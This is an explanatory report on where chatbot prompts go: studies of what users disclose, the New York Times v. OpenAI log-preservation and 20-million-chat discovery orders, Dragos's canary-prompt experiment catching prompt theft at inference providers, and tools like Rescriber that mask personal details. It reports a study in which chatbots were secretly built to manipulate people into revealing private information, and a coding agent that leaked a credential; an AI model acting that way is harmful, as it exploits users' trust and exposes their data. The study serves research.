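Some of the reasoning was mistaken. Two students thought it safe to share part of someone's information, and one of them pasted an insurance document from just below the name. Yet Maria's job, town, age and illness could be enough to identify her without a name. Two students were willing to share details they believed were already public, but an AI company that also holds a person's private chats can learn more by combining the two than from either alone.

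The study is small, and its students were younger and more technically skilled than most people. The documents weren't really theirs, so they risked less by sharing them. Practice may explain some of the change, because the session with the panel always came second. Most important, the students did much of their reasoning after the panel had drawn their attention to privacy, so the reasons they gave may not explain what they send on an ordinary day.

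### How the assistant's manner affects disclosure

The students were handling documents, but people may confide in a chatbot for other reasons. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often described telling chatbots things they wouldn't tell another person, because the conversation felt private and the chatbot didn't judge them. That feeling of privacy is misleading, because the confidentiality rules that bind licensed therapists don't apply to chatbots.

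The way an assistant talks can strengthen the feeling. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT's messages using human-like language, such as expressions of gladness or sympathy, rose from 30% to around 60% after mid-2024. Donors disclosed personal data in 26% of turns where ChatGPT wrote this way and 20% of turns where it didn't. The subject alone may explain the difference, since an assistant is more likely to express sympathy when someone describes an illness.

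ChatGPT also often ends an answer with a question or an offer of further help. Personal data appeared in about 60% of the conversations in which a donor took up such an offer, and in about 40% of those in which the donor ignored it. Part of this gap comes from how Karnam and colleagues defined taking up an offer, which included giving ChatGPT information it had asked for.

*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that a chatbot's manner affects what people disclose. In this experiment, 84 people in China, mostly students, talked to chatbots secretly designed to elicit a particular kind of private information. Chatbots that used manipulative ways of talking obtained it in about 62% of conversations, compared with 20% for those with the same hidden goal but no such tactics. Participants generally didn't notice, and they trusted the most effective chatbot at least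 as much as the plain one. Many thought the chatbot needed the information to help them, and one found it hard to refuse because it seemed so enthusiastic. Because these chatbots were built to extract information, the size of the effect doesn't carry over to ordinary assistants, but the experiment shows that how much people reveal depends partly on the chatbot's design.

### An informed trade or a habit

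This evidence may mean that people know their text leaves their control and accept the risk in return for better answers. The students' concern with relevance fits this reading, as do the donated histories, where disclosure was high in tasks that benefit from personal details, such as health questions and job applications. The most common health disclosure was an age, gender or occupation that could make the advice more accurate.

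People may instead disclose by habit, sending whatever is at hand without considering it. In the first session, students pasted in contracts containing Social Security numbers to look up a single point. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* who knew a lot about how AI companies use data weren't reliably more worried or more careful than the others. *Chatbot Confessions*, a study of chats shared through links, found that in longer conversations 60% of private disclosures came in the final quarter. The study suggests that people lose sight of privacy as a conversation goes on, though they may also just need to give more details as their questions become more specific.

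The students' behaviour after they saw the panel suggests that they had disclosed details in the first session out of habit, not because they had weighed the risk and accepted it. Eight of them removed or disguised details once the panel reminded them about privacy. This is only partial evidence, because the panel also made removal much easier, and students who had deliberately accepted the risk would respond to that too. Stronger evidence comes from four students who, after seeing the panel at least once, began cutting details out by hand before they pressed send. This took as much effort as it would have in the first session, but they were now thinking about privacy.

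Once they were paying attention, the students mostly kept what the task needed and removed what it didn't, as the first reading predicts. This is encouraging for privacy-conscious delegation, because a local model that applied the same rule would do what these users chose to do when they stopped to think. Students who kept details on the slight chance of improving the answer would find such a model less welcome.

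A fair trade also requires people to understand its terms, and few seem to. Two students turned off the chatbot's memory without being sure what that would do. One of them also opted out of letting OpenAI train on his chats and then stopped removing details, although opting out doesn't stop the company from receiving and storing them. A third student said she would opt out too, but left training on after reading a description of the setting that was modelled on OpenAI's own.

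## What providers do with stored chats

An AI company's terms let it use stored chats for several purposes, and a court can add others. The best-documented example is a copyright suit *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper alleges they built their AI systems on its articles without permission, and other news publishers and a group of authors are pursuing similar claims in the same proceedings. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it had reproduced their work.

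### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI's policy is to remove a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats* reports that the publishers feared losing evidence, arguing that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall would be the most likely to delete the chat or use a temporary one. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats users had deleted. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

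The publishers asked again, and on 13 May Wang (2025), in *Order*, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would save such chats voluntarily, and the publishers' latest letter suggested there were a great many. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she replied that it was too early to weigh the burden against the needs of the case, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

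The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most companies that use OpenAI's API. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, which OpenAI sells to large organisations and universities. It also didn't affect API customers with a *zero data retention* agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers.

OpenAI appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. In its June filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order forced it to abandon its commitment to let users decide whether it kept their conversations. Stein rejected the appeal. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that he suggested the user agreement already allowed OpenAI to keep data for a legal process. OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days does have an exception for legal and security reasons, but people who press "delete" probably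 don't have it in mind. A few users tried to join the case to object, but the court turned them away because they weren't parties to it.

The publishers and OpenAI later agreed to end the duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which Wang approved on 9 October, let OpenAI resume deleting chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests sent from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving chats from certain accounts, which the agreement identified by internet domain.

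In an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025. The order came in May, but OpenAI would still have held chats deleted in the previous 30 days. It says only a small legal and security team can see this data and nobody else will receive it "at this time". According to press reports, the publishers began searching the preserved logs in July. Both accounts could be true if the publishers' lawyers searched the logs without receiving a copy.

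According to the same reports, the preserved logs held only ChatGPT's answers. These can still reveal private information, because answers often repeat what is in the prompt. Maria's finished cover letter would contain her name and Tom's phone number, and perhaps the reason she left her job.

### The dispute over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted chats that users hadn't deleted. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers asked the court for 120 million before eventually accepting 20 million. The conversations came from consumer accounts and ran from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI (2025) explained in a filing of 10 December that the two sides had to use a sample because the company compresses old chats for long-term storage, so finding every mention of *The New York Times* would have meant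 unpacking and processing billions of conversations.

OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, but in October 2025 the publishers demanded all of it. OpenAI proposed searching for agreed terms and for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles. For the remaining chats, it would provide statistics from classifiers, software that sorts conversations by type, so that no outsider would have to read them. The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works. In a sample of 20 million, that is 200 to 1,200 conversations, or more than 16,000 irrelevant ones for each relevant one.

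On 7 November, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after removing identifying details, and in December she refused to reconsider. She held that every chat was relevant, because those that reproduced articles bore on the publishers' claims and the rest bore on OpenAI's defence of *fair use*, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI argues partly that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' work, so the publishers could reasonably want to check that.

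Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but thought the safeguards addressed them. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI held, the company would de-identify it, and a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with it. She also pointed to a music-copyright case in which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had to produce 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered to produce them, and that the court there therefore never had to weigh users' privacy.

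OpenAI's strongest precedent was *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision of the appeals court whose rulings bind both judges. A lower court had ordered disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations involving hundreds of innocent people. The appeals court held that the judge should first have limited the disclosure to relevant conversations. It also found a protective order insufficient, because the other side would still receive the conversations. But the precedent helps OpenAI only if most of the 20 million chats are irrelevant, and Wang had found that they were all relevant.

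OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard. The *Times* had used OpenAI's models internally, and when OpenAI asked for those logs, the newspaper claimed *reporter's privilege*, which journalists can claim to protect their sources and unpublished work. Wang declined to order the release of the logs. According to OpenAI, all parties agreed that the 20 million conversations also included privileged material, but the users who wrote them weren't in court to claim the privilege. OpenAI argued on their behalf, although it had its own reasons to keep the conversations from its opponents.

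Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Under this lenient test, a district judge can uphold an order without agreeing that handing over everything was the best choice, as long as the magistrate judge was entitled to make that choice.

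### How OpenAI de-identified the chats

Before the handover, OpenAI ran the sample through software that removes identifying details. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), a notice to users, describes the software as removing PII and other information, such as passwords. In court, OpenAI stressed in two sworn statements that the software wasn't designed to remove private details that don't directly identify anyone, including medical and financial information. A user who read only the notice might not realize that their health questions could remain in the sample.

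On 15 January 2026, Wang called the amount of OpenAI's redaction "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo it quickly and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). The excess redactions may have covered private facts such as illnesses, or only harmless words that the software mistook for names. Either way, the publishers' interest in readable evidence conflicts directly with the users' interest in thorough redaction.

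The publishers' outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hire can see the chats. They can search the text but can't copy or print anything that isn't directly relevant to the case, according to OpenAI's account in Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. A *Times* spokesperson, quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, said no user's privacy was at risk because OpenAI had anonymised the chats itself and a protective order covered them. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* calls both safeguards "nonsense", partly because researchers have often traced supposedly anonymous records back to people.

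### Where the case stands

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on a way to de-identify these logs too. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. OpenAI had called the handover one of the largest transfers of personal information ever ordered by a US district court when it covered 20 million logs, and the new order raised the total to 108 million.

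In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding evidence. They accuse it of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian article *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, adds that OpenAI had allegedly gathered about 78 million anonymised chats before the suit began and used them to study how far ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright. The publishers base this on the April testimony of an OpenAI engineer, whom Wang had found badly prepared for earlier questioning.

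*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately comment on the motion when asked. If the accusation is true, it weakens OpenAI's privacy argument, because the company had asked the publishers to accept the results of its own searches instead of seeing the chats. That request is reasonable only if the publishers can trust what OpenAI tells them about its data.

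OpenAI says it has complied with the order to hand over the 20 million chats (*Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, its running account of the case). As of 2 November, the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether either side should win without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

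### Everyday uses of stored chats

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they store conversations and use them to train their models, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (September 2026). Users can delete past chats or turn off some of these uses, but the companies may keep flagged conversations longer for legal purposes.

Business customers get better terms. The following table shows what OpenAI told customers in 2025 about each product.

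| Product | How long OpenAI keeps chats | Training on chats | Under the May 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Unless the user opts out | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team (now Business) | Each user decides; deleted chats go within 30 days | Not by default | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The organisation's administrators decide; deleted chats go within 30 days | Not by default | No |
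| API | Logs go after 30 days; some features store text for longer | Not by default | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | Not at all | Not by default | No |

Providers' training policies for businesses and consumers differ mainly in their defaults. Business chats are excluded from training by default, while consumers have to find and understand a setting to exclude theirs. Few consumers are likely to do so, judging by the students Hadi Nezhad and colleagues observed.

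Providers give several reasons for keeping and using chats. They want to improve their products and to notice dangerous uses, such as someone planning an attack with the assistant's help. In November 2025 OpenAI announced plans to automate this monitoring, so that only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, would reach a small team of human reviewers. Providers can also be legally required to keep chats, as the preservation order showed. And people often want to see their old chats, so the provider has to store them.

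OpenAI also uses chats for its own research. Its lawyers told the court that it always de-identifies conversations before analysing their content. Chatterji and colleagues' study of a million messages followed this practice, and the researchers were not allowed to read the messages.

Critics object to how much data the companies keep and how little outsiders can check. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University who led a 2025 study of AI and privacy, told ABC News that outsiders don't really know which details companies remove from chats before training on them. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, responded to OpenAI's privacy argument in the *Times* case by saying that a company that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes him as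 adding that companies shouldn't keep data longer than they need it.

Kriger's argument is strongest for text kept after its original purpose has ended, and weakest for history that users choose to keep. OpenAI can answer prompts without storing them, an option it calls zero data retention. It offers this to business customers but not on its consumer plans, although consumers also tell ChatGPT about their health and families.

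Temporary chats are the closest option most consumers have to zero retention. King recommends them because companies may use less text from these chats for training. Kochar and colleagues found that several providers still keep a copy for a while. The 2025 court order overrode OpenAI's promises to delete text later and required it to preserve temporary chats too. OpenAI had no stored text from zero-retention customers to preserve.

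### What could happen to Maria's request

Suppose Maria wrote to ChatGPT from a free account. Unless she had opted out, OpenAI could train its models on her request, including the mention of her cancer treatment and Tom's phone number. Software might remove the phone number first, but it would be less likely to remove the mention of her illness. A safety reviewer is unlikely to read her request, because nothing in it suggests harm to anyone.

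If she had written it between December 2022 and November 2024, it could be among the 20 million conversations, though the odds are low. If OpenAI held at least ten billion chats, each had at most a one in 500 chance of being selected. In a selected chat, the software, as OpenAI described it in court, would remove both names and the phone number but leave the cancer treatment, the nine years in intensive care and the words "brother-in-law". The publishers' lawyers could read about her illness, though they would have no reason to look for a nurse in Leeds.

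If she had written and deleted the request in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to keep at least the answer. Because she lives in the United Kingdom, the October agreement then allowed the company to delete it. If a nurse in Boston had done the same, OpenAI would still have a copy in its separate store.

A business account would keep Maria's text out of training by default, but on an Enterprise plan her employer's administrators would decide how long it was stored. That could be awkward for someone applying for a job elsewhere. Tom has no setting to change because the chat isn't in his account, so only Maria could have kept his number from OpenAI, by leaving it out.

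## How prompts reach outsiders

The publishers suing OpenAI had to ask a judge for other people's conversations, but thieves and dishonest resellers copy prompts without permission, and their victims seldom notice because the originals stay in place. In 2026 the industrial security company Dragos ran an experiment to make such copying visible. HD Moore, its chief research officer, reported the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). He also created Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems.

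### Two million prompts with bait in them

Between July and November, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web address and *canary credentials*, which are decoy passwords or keys that trigger an alert when someone tries them. Many of the credentials were keys to accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and logged everything visitors did.

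*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains why a decoy secret is good evidence of a leak. Dragos put each secret in one prompt, sent that prompt to one provider and never used the secret again. Dragos also controlled the accounts and servers where anyone trying the secret would turn up. Nobody can realistically guess an AWS key, so a login with one means that somebody read the prompt or got the key from somebody who had. Dragos could then look up the model, router and privacy setting used for that prompt.

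A visit to one of the web addresses is weaker evidence than a login with someone else's key, which has far fewer innocent explanations. Some assistants open links to answer a question, and security software opens them to check for malware.

The services included AI labs, routers, a marketplace where individuals resell access to models, and *inference providers*, companies that run models on their own machines for other firms' apps. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the method Dragos built to trace which of these handled a request. Each traced request included the address of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped its own error message around the one it had received, and the nested messages showed the chain of routers. Dragos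 traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred passed through a system it couldn't identify.

### Who used the bait

Attackers broke into three inference providers, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attackers tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add their own users so they could return.

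Some of those keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, not reading stored ones, but KBY Technologies points out that nobody has confirmed the cause. If Dragos is right, a setting that forbids storage couldn't have protected the requests. In the other two breaches, some requests were stolen despite carrying a zero-data-retention setting.

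A couple of hundred keys is about 0.01% of two million prompts, but that percentage doesn't measure the risk to an average prompt, because the attackers took everything Dragos sent to that provider during the periods in question and may have taken nothing at other times and places. Real customers' requests were passing through the same systems. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

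Marketplace sellers obtained prompts without a break-in by offering models at the lowest price, switching on logging and reading what customers sent. The sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. Customers could end up with such a seller without choosing the marketplace. Dragos found a router that had been quietly forwarding some of its traffic there, though the router's operator has since told Dragos that this has stopped.

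A Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name used software to open the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those that Dragos had marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The same software also opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to US companies hosting the lab's models, so choosing an American company didn't keep the text away from the lab.

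On 24 November the Chinese developer MiniMax published an explanation of similar behaviour. As summarised in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a security system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some automatically. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the addresses. Apart from the visits to the addresses, it found no sign that outsiders had received prompts or answers.

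One of Dragos's observations looks suspicious but may have an innocent explanation. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted the secret link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so it concludes that the person who posted it had a stored copy of the whole prompt. But a log of web addresses would also have held the full link, and if the provider was MiniMax, its staff may have been looking into Dragos's complaint. The episode shows that a provider kept at least part of a prompt for more than three weeks.

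Careless handling caused another leak. On 21 November the inference provider Together AI disclosed that one of its AI coding agents had put a credential in a public code repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the credential gave access to a private store of customers' prompts, which the company had collected for testing. Most of the prompts dated from four days in June and July. An outsider downloaded them and, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, then tested secrets found in the text, including five of Dragos's decoys. Without Together AI's own account of the leak, a login with one of these decoys would have been hard to tell from the result of a break-in.

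### How far to trust the findings

Dragos sells security products and services, including software for checking suppliers, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. It hasn't named the three breached providers, so outsiders can't check those cases.

However, other companies have confirmed parts of the account, even though they had reason to play it down. Together AI found the decoys among its leaked prompts. After investigating the findings, OpenRouter, the router, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. (An endpoint is one provider's connection point for one model.) OpenRouter hasn't named the three providers, and they may not be the three that Dragos found to be breached. It also said that the research showed no breach of OpenRouter's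 own systems.

The experiment probably undercounts theft, because it detects only readers who want credentials and act on what they read. Maria's request contains no key to test or link to open, so the experiment would not detect a thief who read about her cancer treatment.

### Notion's chats at Fireworks AI

Notion, an app for notes and documents, has a built-in assistant called Notion AI. Notion used an inference provider, Fireworks AI, to run some of its models and to sort customers' chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. The sorting put chat transcripts on Fireworks' systems, and attackers copied some of the transcripts in October 2026.

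*Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how an attacker reached Fireworks' customer data, based on the company's own update about its second security incident. On 23 October, someone attacked a cloud company that ran Fireworks' development machines. The next day, the attacker used access gained there to get into the machines and took passwords and keys, datasets and partial models belonging to some of Fireworks' customers. Fireworks linked the attack to a group that resells stolen access to language models.

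According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that attackers had obtained a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks the next morning and deleted all its data there on 4 November, eleven days after the attackers got in. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might also have customer data, and on 9 November Notion wrote to the affected customers, who made up less than 1% of its workspaces (the areas where a team or person keeps documents).

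Fireworks had promised in its contract not to retain Notion's data, but Notion acknowledged on its help page, which Cornelißen quotes, that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Notion discovered this only when it investigated the theft. The zero-retention customers in the *Times* case were safe because OpenAI had stored nothing, so that protection depends on the provider keeping its promise.

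Notion stresses that most of the transcripts were "unattributable", meaning they had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. This protects someone who asked for a summary of a public report, but not Maria, whose request begins with her name and the post she wants.

Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into the assistant. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, gave its customers similar advice after the Dragos report. This works well for credentials, because a cancelled key is useless to a thief. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Notion also found exposed keys to other companies' services, which their owners could cancel. But Maria can't change her medical history, and Tom would have to change his phone number because of a letter he never saw.

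Attackers can also watch requests in progress. NEAR AI (2026), another company that runs models, reported that an intruder on one of its servers could have observed users' requests on 8 November.

### An open database and a public link

Outsiders can sometimes read prompts without breaking into anything. In October 2026, news outlets reported that 302.ai, a reseller of AI models, had left a database unprotected on the internet. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes private AI chats and business documents among the files, and *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher total. These totals count files, not people, and one customer may have uploaded thousands. Someone who used 302.ai to reach a well-protected model still depended on the reseller to secure its own storage, and the model's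 developer could do nothing about that.

Users also publish chats themselves, sometimes without realising how widely. ChatGPT can turn a conversation into a web page that anyone with the link can open. In 2025 the sharing window included a checkbox that let search engines list the page. At the end of July the magazine Fast Company reported that nearly 4,500 of these conversations, some on very personal subjects, could be found through a Google search. OpenAI withdrew the option almost immediately, conceding that it made accidental sharing too easy, and began working to remove the pages from search results.

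The pages didn't show users' account names, but the chats could still identify people. *Chatbot Confessions* found that private disclosures in longer chats tend to come near the end, so someone who remembers only the opening question may misjudge what the link reveals.

### What a different choice would have changed

The following table compares who held the text in each case with what the user could have known or done.

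| Case | Who held the text | Could the user have known? | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breached inference providers | A provider, often chosen by a router | Only by checking where the router sent each request | Little, since the providers themselves didn't know |
| Marketplace sellers | An individual with logging switched on | Not if a router forwarded the request secretly | Going directly to the model's operator |
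| Notion and Fireworks | A supplier to the app, on another supplier's machines | Perhaps about Fireworks, but hardly about its cloud company | An assistant that didn't use Fireworks, though nobody had a reason to prefer one |
| 302.ai | The reseller | Yes, because the user signed up with it | Going directly to the model's operator |
| ChatGPT's shared links | Anyone who searched | Yes, if they read the text beside the box | Not ticking the box, or not sharing the chat |

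People who used 302.ai or shared a ChatGPT link had dealt with the company or feature that exposed them, but the theft that affected Notion's users began two companies further down the chain. A user comparing assistants would look at the quality of the answers and perhaps the privacy policy. Neither gives much idea of how well a supplier's cloud company protects its machines.

Developers who use a router have somewhat more control. OpenRouter lets them restrict a request to zero-retention endpoints or exclude providers that may store data, which it allows by default. Turning off training in the account settings excludes only companies that train on prompts, not those that keep them. Dragos recommends choosing the provider by name and then testing whether the settings change where requests go. These steps reduce the number of companies involved, but the Dragos findings show that a provider,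 or an intruder in its systems, can ignore the settings.

According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, Dragos thinks sending prompts directly to the company that runs the model exposes them least, if they must go to someone else's servers. This would have kept Maria's request away from the marketplace sellers and 302.ai. But Dragos also recorded large US providers returning after a request to open links, one of them more than two months later.

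If users run a model on their own machine, none of these companies receive the prompt. Free programs such as Ollama can do this, provided the user doesn't switch on the program's cloud mode. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for this purpose costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams self-hosting makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

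## Tools that warn people before they send

Running a strong model at home is expensive, but a small local model can check a draft for personal details before the user sends it to a hosted one. *Rescriber* (2024), by Zhou, Wu and colleagues, describes a Chrome extension of the same name that does this for ChatGPT. The extension highlights personal details in the message box and lets the user decide what to do about each.

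### How Rescriber works

When the user stops typing, Rescriber has a language model check the draft for 13 categories of information, including names, phone numbers, places, organisations, dates, durations, health, money and education. The model's instructions exclude public information, so it should not flag Taylor Swift's name in a question about her, but it should flag a celebrity's name in a private email. Rescriber then highlights the flagged details and gives each a numbered placeholder, so two people become NAME1 and NAME2.

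The user can replace each detail, abstract it, or leave it as it is. Replacing a detail puts the placeholder everywhere the detail appears. Rescriber replaces longer details first, because otherwise masking an age of 15 would also change part of the year 2015. Abstracting a detail makes the model rewrite the message with something vaguer, such as "young adults" for "20 years old". ChatGPT receives only the edited message.

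ChatGPT's answer often repeats the placeholders. Rescriber keeps a list on the user's computer that matches each placeholder to the original, and uses it to restore the originals in the answer on the screen. Zhou and colleagues call this *write-back*. If Maria replaces both names, ChatGPT drafts a letter from NAME1, but she sees and can copy a letter from Maria Keller. Abstracted details have no placeholder, so they stay vague in the answer.

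These steps keep the original text from outsiders only if the model that checks the draft runs on the user's own computer. Zhou and colleagues built one version with Llama 3 8B, an open model that runs on recent Apple computers with at least 16 GB of memory. They built another with GPT-4o to see how much better a strong model would do, but it is useful only for comparison because it sends the unedited draft to OpenAI.

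### What it misses and what it flags needlessly

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions and Presidio, Microsoft's free detector, on 240 texts from a public dataset of personal details. *Recall* is the share of personal details a tool found, and *precision* is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rescriber with GPT-4o | 88% | 94% |
| Rescriber with Llama 3 8B | 63% | 94% |
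| Presidio | 68% | 69% |

The local version missed more than a third of the details. Zhou and colleagues conclude that both versions outperform Presidio, but Presidio found slightly more details than the local version. Only about 6% of the local version's flags were wrong, compared with 31% of Presidio's. The local version was slower, taking an average of 3.4 seconds to check a text on a laptop-class Apple chip. Someone who types a question and immediately presses Enter could send it before the highlights appear.

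In early tests, Rescriber masked a person's name but missed the same name where a comma separated its two parts. The GPT-4o version now groups such variants together, but the local version skips this step because it takes too long.

Other errors come from the list of categories, which doesn't mention body measurements. The GPT-4o version followed the list and ignored one user's height and weight. The smaller model strayed from its instructions and flagged them, which the user preferred.

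People were fairly tolerant of needless flags. One person was surprised that Rescriber had flagged the bookshop chain Barnes & Noble, but decided it made sense because the chain had few branches near the place named in the prompt. People were much less forgiving when Rescriber missed something. "It loses all of its reputability with me right away," said one man after it overlooked a detail he had expected it to catch.

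### Twelve people try it

These reactions come from interviews with 12 ChatGPT users in the United States. Zhou and colleagues chose only people who already had privacy concerns about ChatGPT, and 11 of them said they had tried to limit what they shared. Each used both versions of Rescriber, without knowing which was which, on a prompt of their own and on one of three prepared tasks. The tasks were answering an email, analysing a table of travel data and writing a thank-you letter to a therapist.

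In 84% of attempts, the participant was satisfied with ChatGPT's answer. In those attempts, participants replaced or generalized an average of 30 details in the table, 3.7 in the email, 2.8 in the letter and 1.3 in their own prompts. The last figure would probably be higher in everyday use, because many participants didn't want to show the researchers their most private prompts and brought less sensitive ones. Participants changed names, places and times most often.

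Participants changed about twice as many details with the GPT-4o version as with the local one (8.0 against 4.1), but their ratings of the two didn't differ significantly. The study had only twelve participants, too few to reveal a modest difference. Still, people probably judge such a tool by what it shows them, since they aren't told what it missed.

The researchers had GPT-4o compare answers to the edited prompts with answers to the originals. A score of 3 meant the two were equally good, and a lower score meant the answer to the original was better. The content of the answers scored between 2.7 and 2.9 on every task except the table, which scored 2.4 because GPT-4o handled so many placeholders poorly. These scores cover only the attempts that satisfied the participant, so they probably leave out the edits that harmed the answers most.

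One woman removed health details from her prompt and expected a worse answer, but found it much the same. Participants liked write-back and being able to replace everything with one click. They had more trouble with abstraction because they couldn't predict the result. The GPT-4o version once turned "KCMO" (Kansas City, Missouri) into "major city in Midwest" and another time into "my city".

A larger experiment also suggests that flags help. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), 188 people talked to a chatbot about their use of AI in job interviews. Some could then edit the transcript, either unaided or with software that flagged identifying details and suggested changes. The suggestions significantly reduced the number of identifying details, while people who edited unaided sometimes added new ones. All groups felt about equally in control. Because the editing came after the conversation,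 the experiment can't show how people would react to flags while they were trying to get an answer.

### A privacy panel inside the assistant

An AI company could build such checks into its own assistant. The ten computer science students who pasted in whole contracts until a panel interrupted them were testing a design like this, and *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports what they learned from it.

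Besides listing details to mask, the panel had shortcuts to ChatGPT's memory and training settings, and five questions and answers about privacy. The detector ran in the browser and could recognise every name, address and number of the flagged types that the researchers had planted in the tasks, so it was far more reliable than a real detector would be.

Hadi Nezhad and colleagues observed that the panel got most students to mask details and led five of them to use at least one of the privacy settings.

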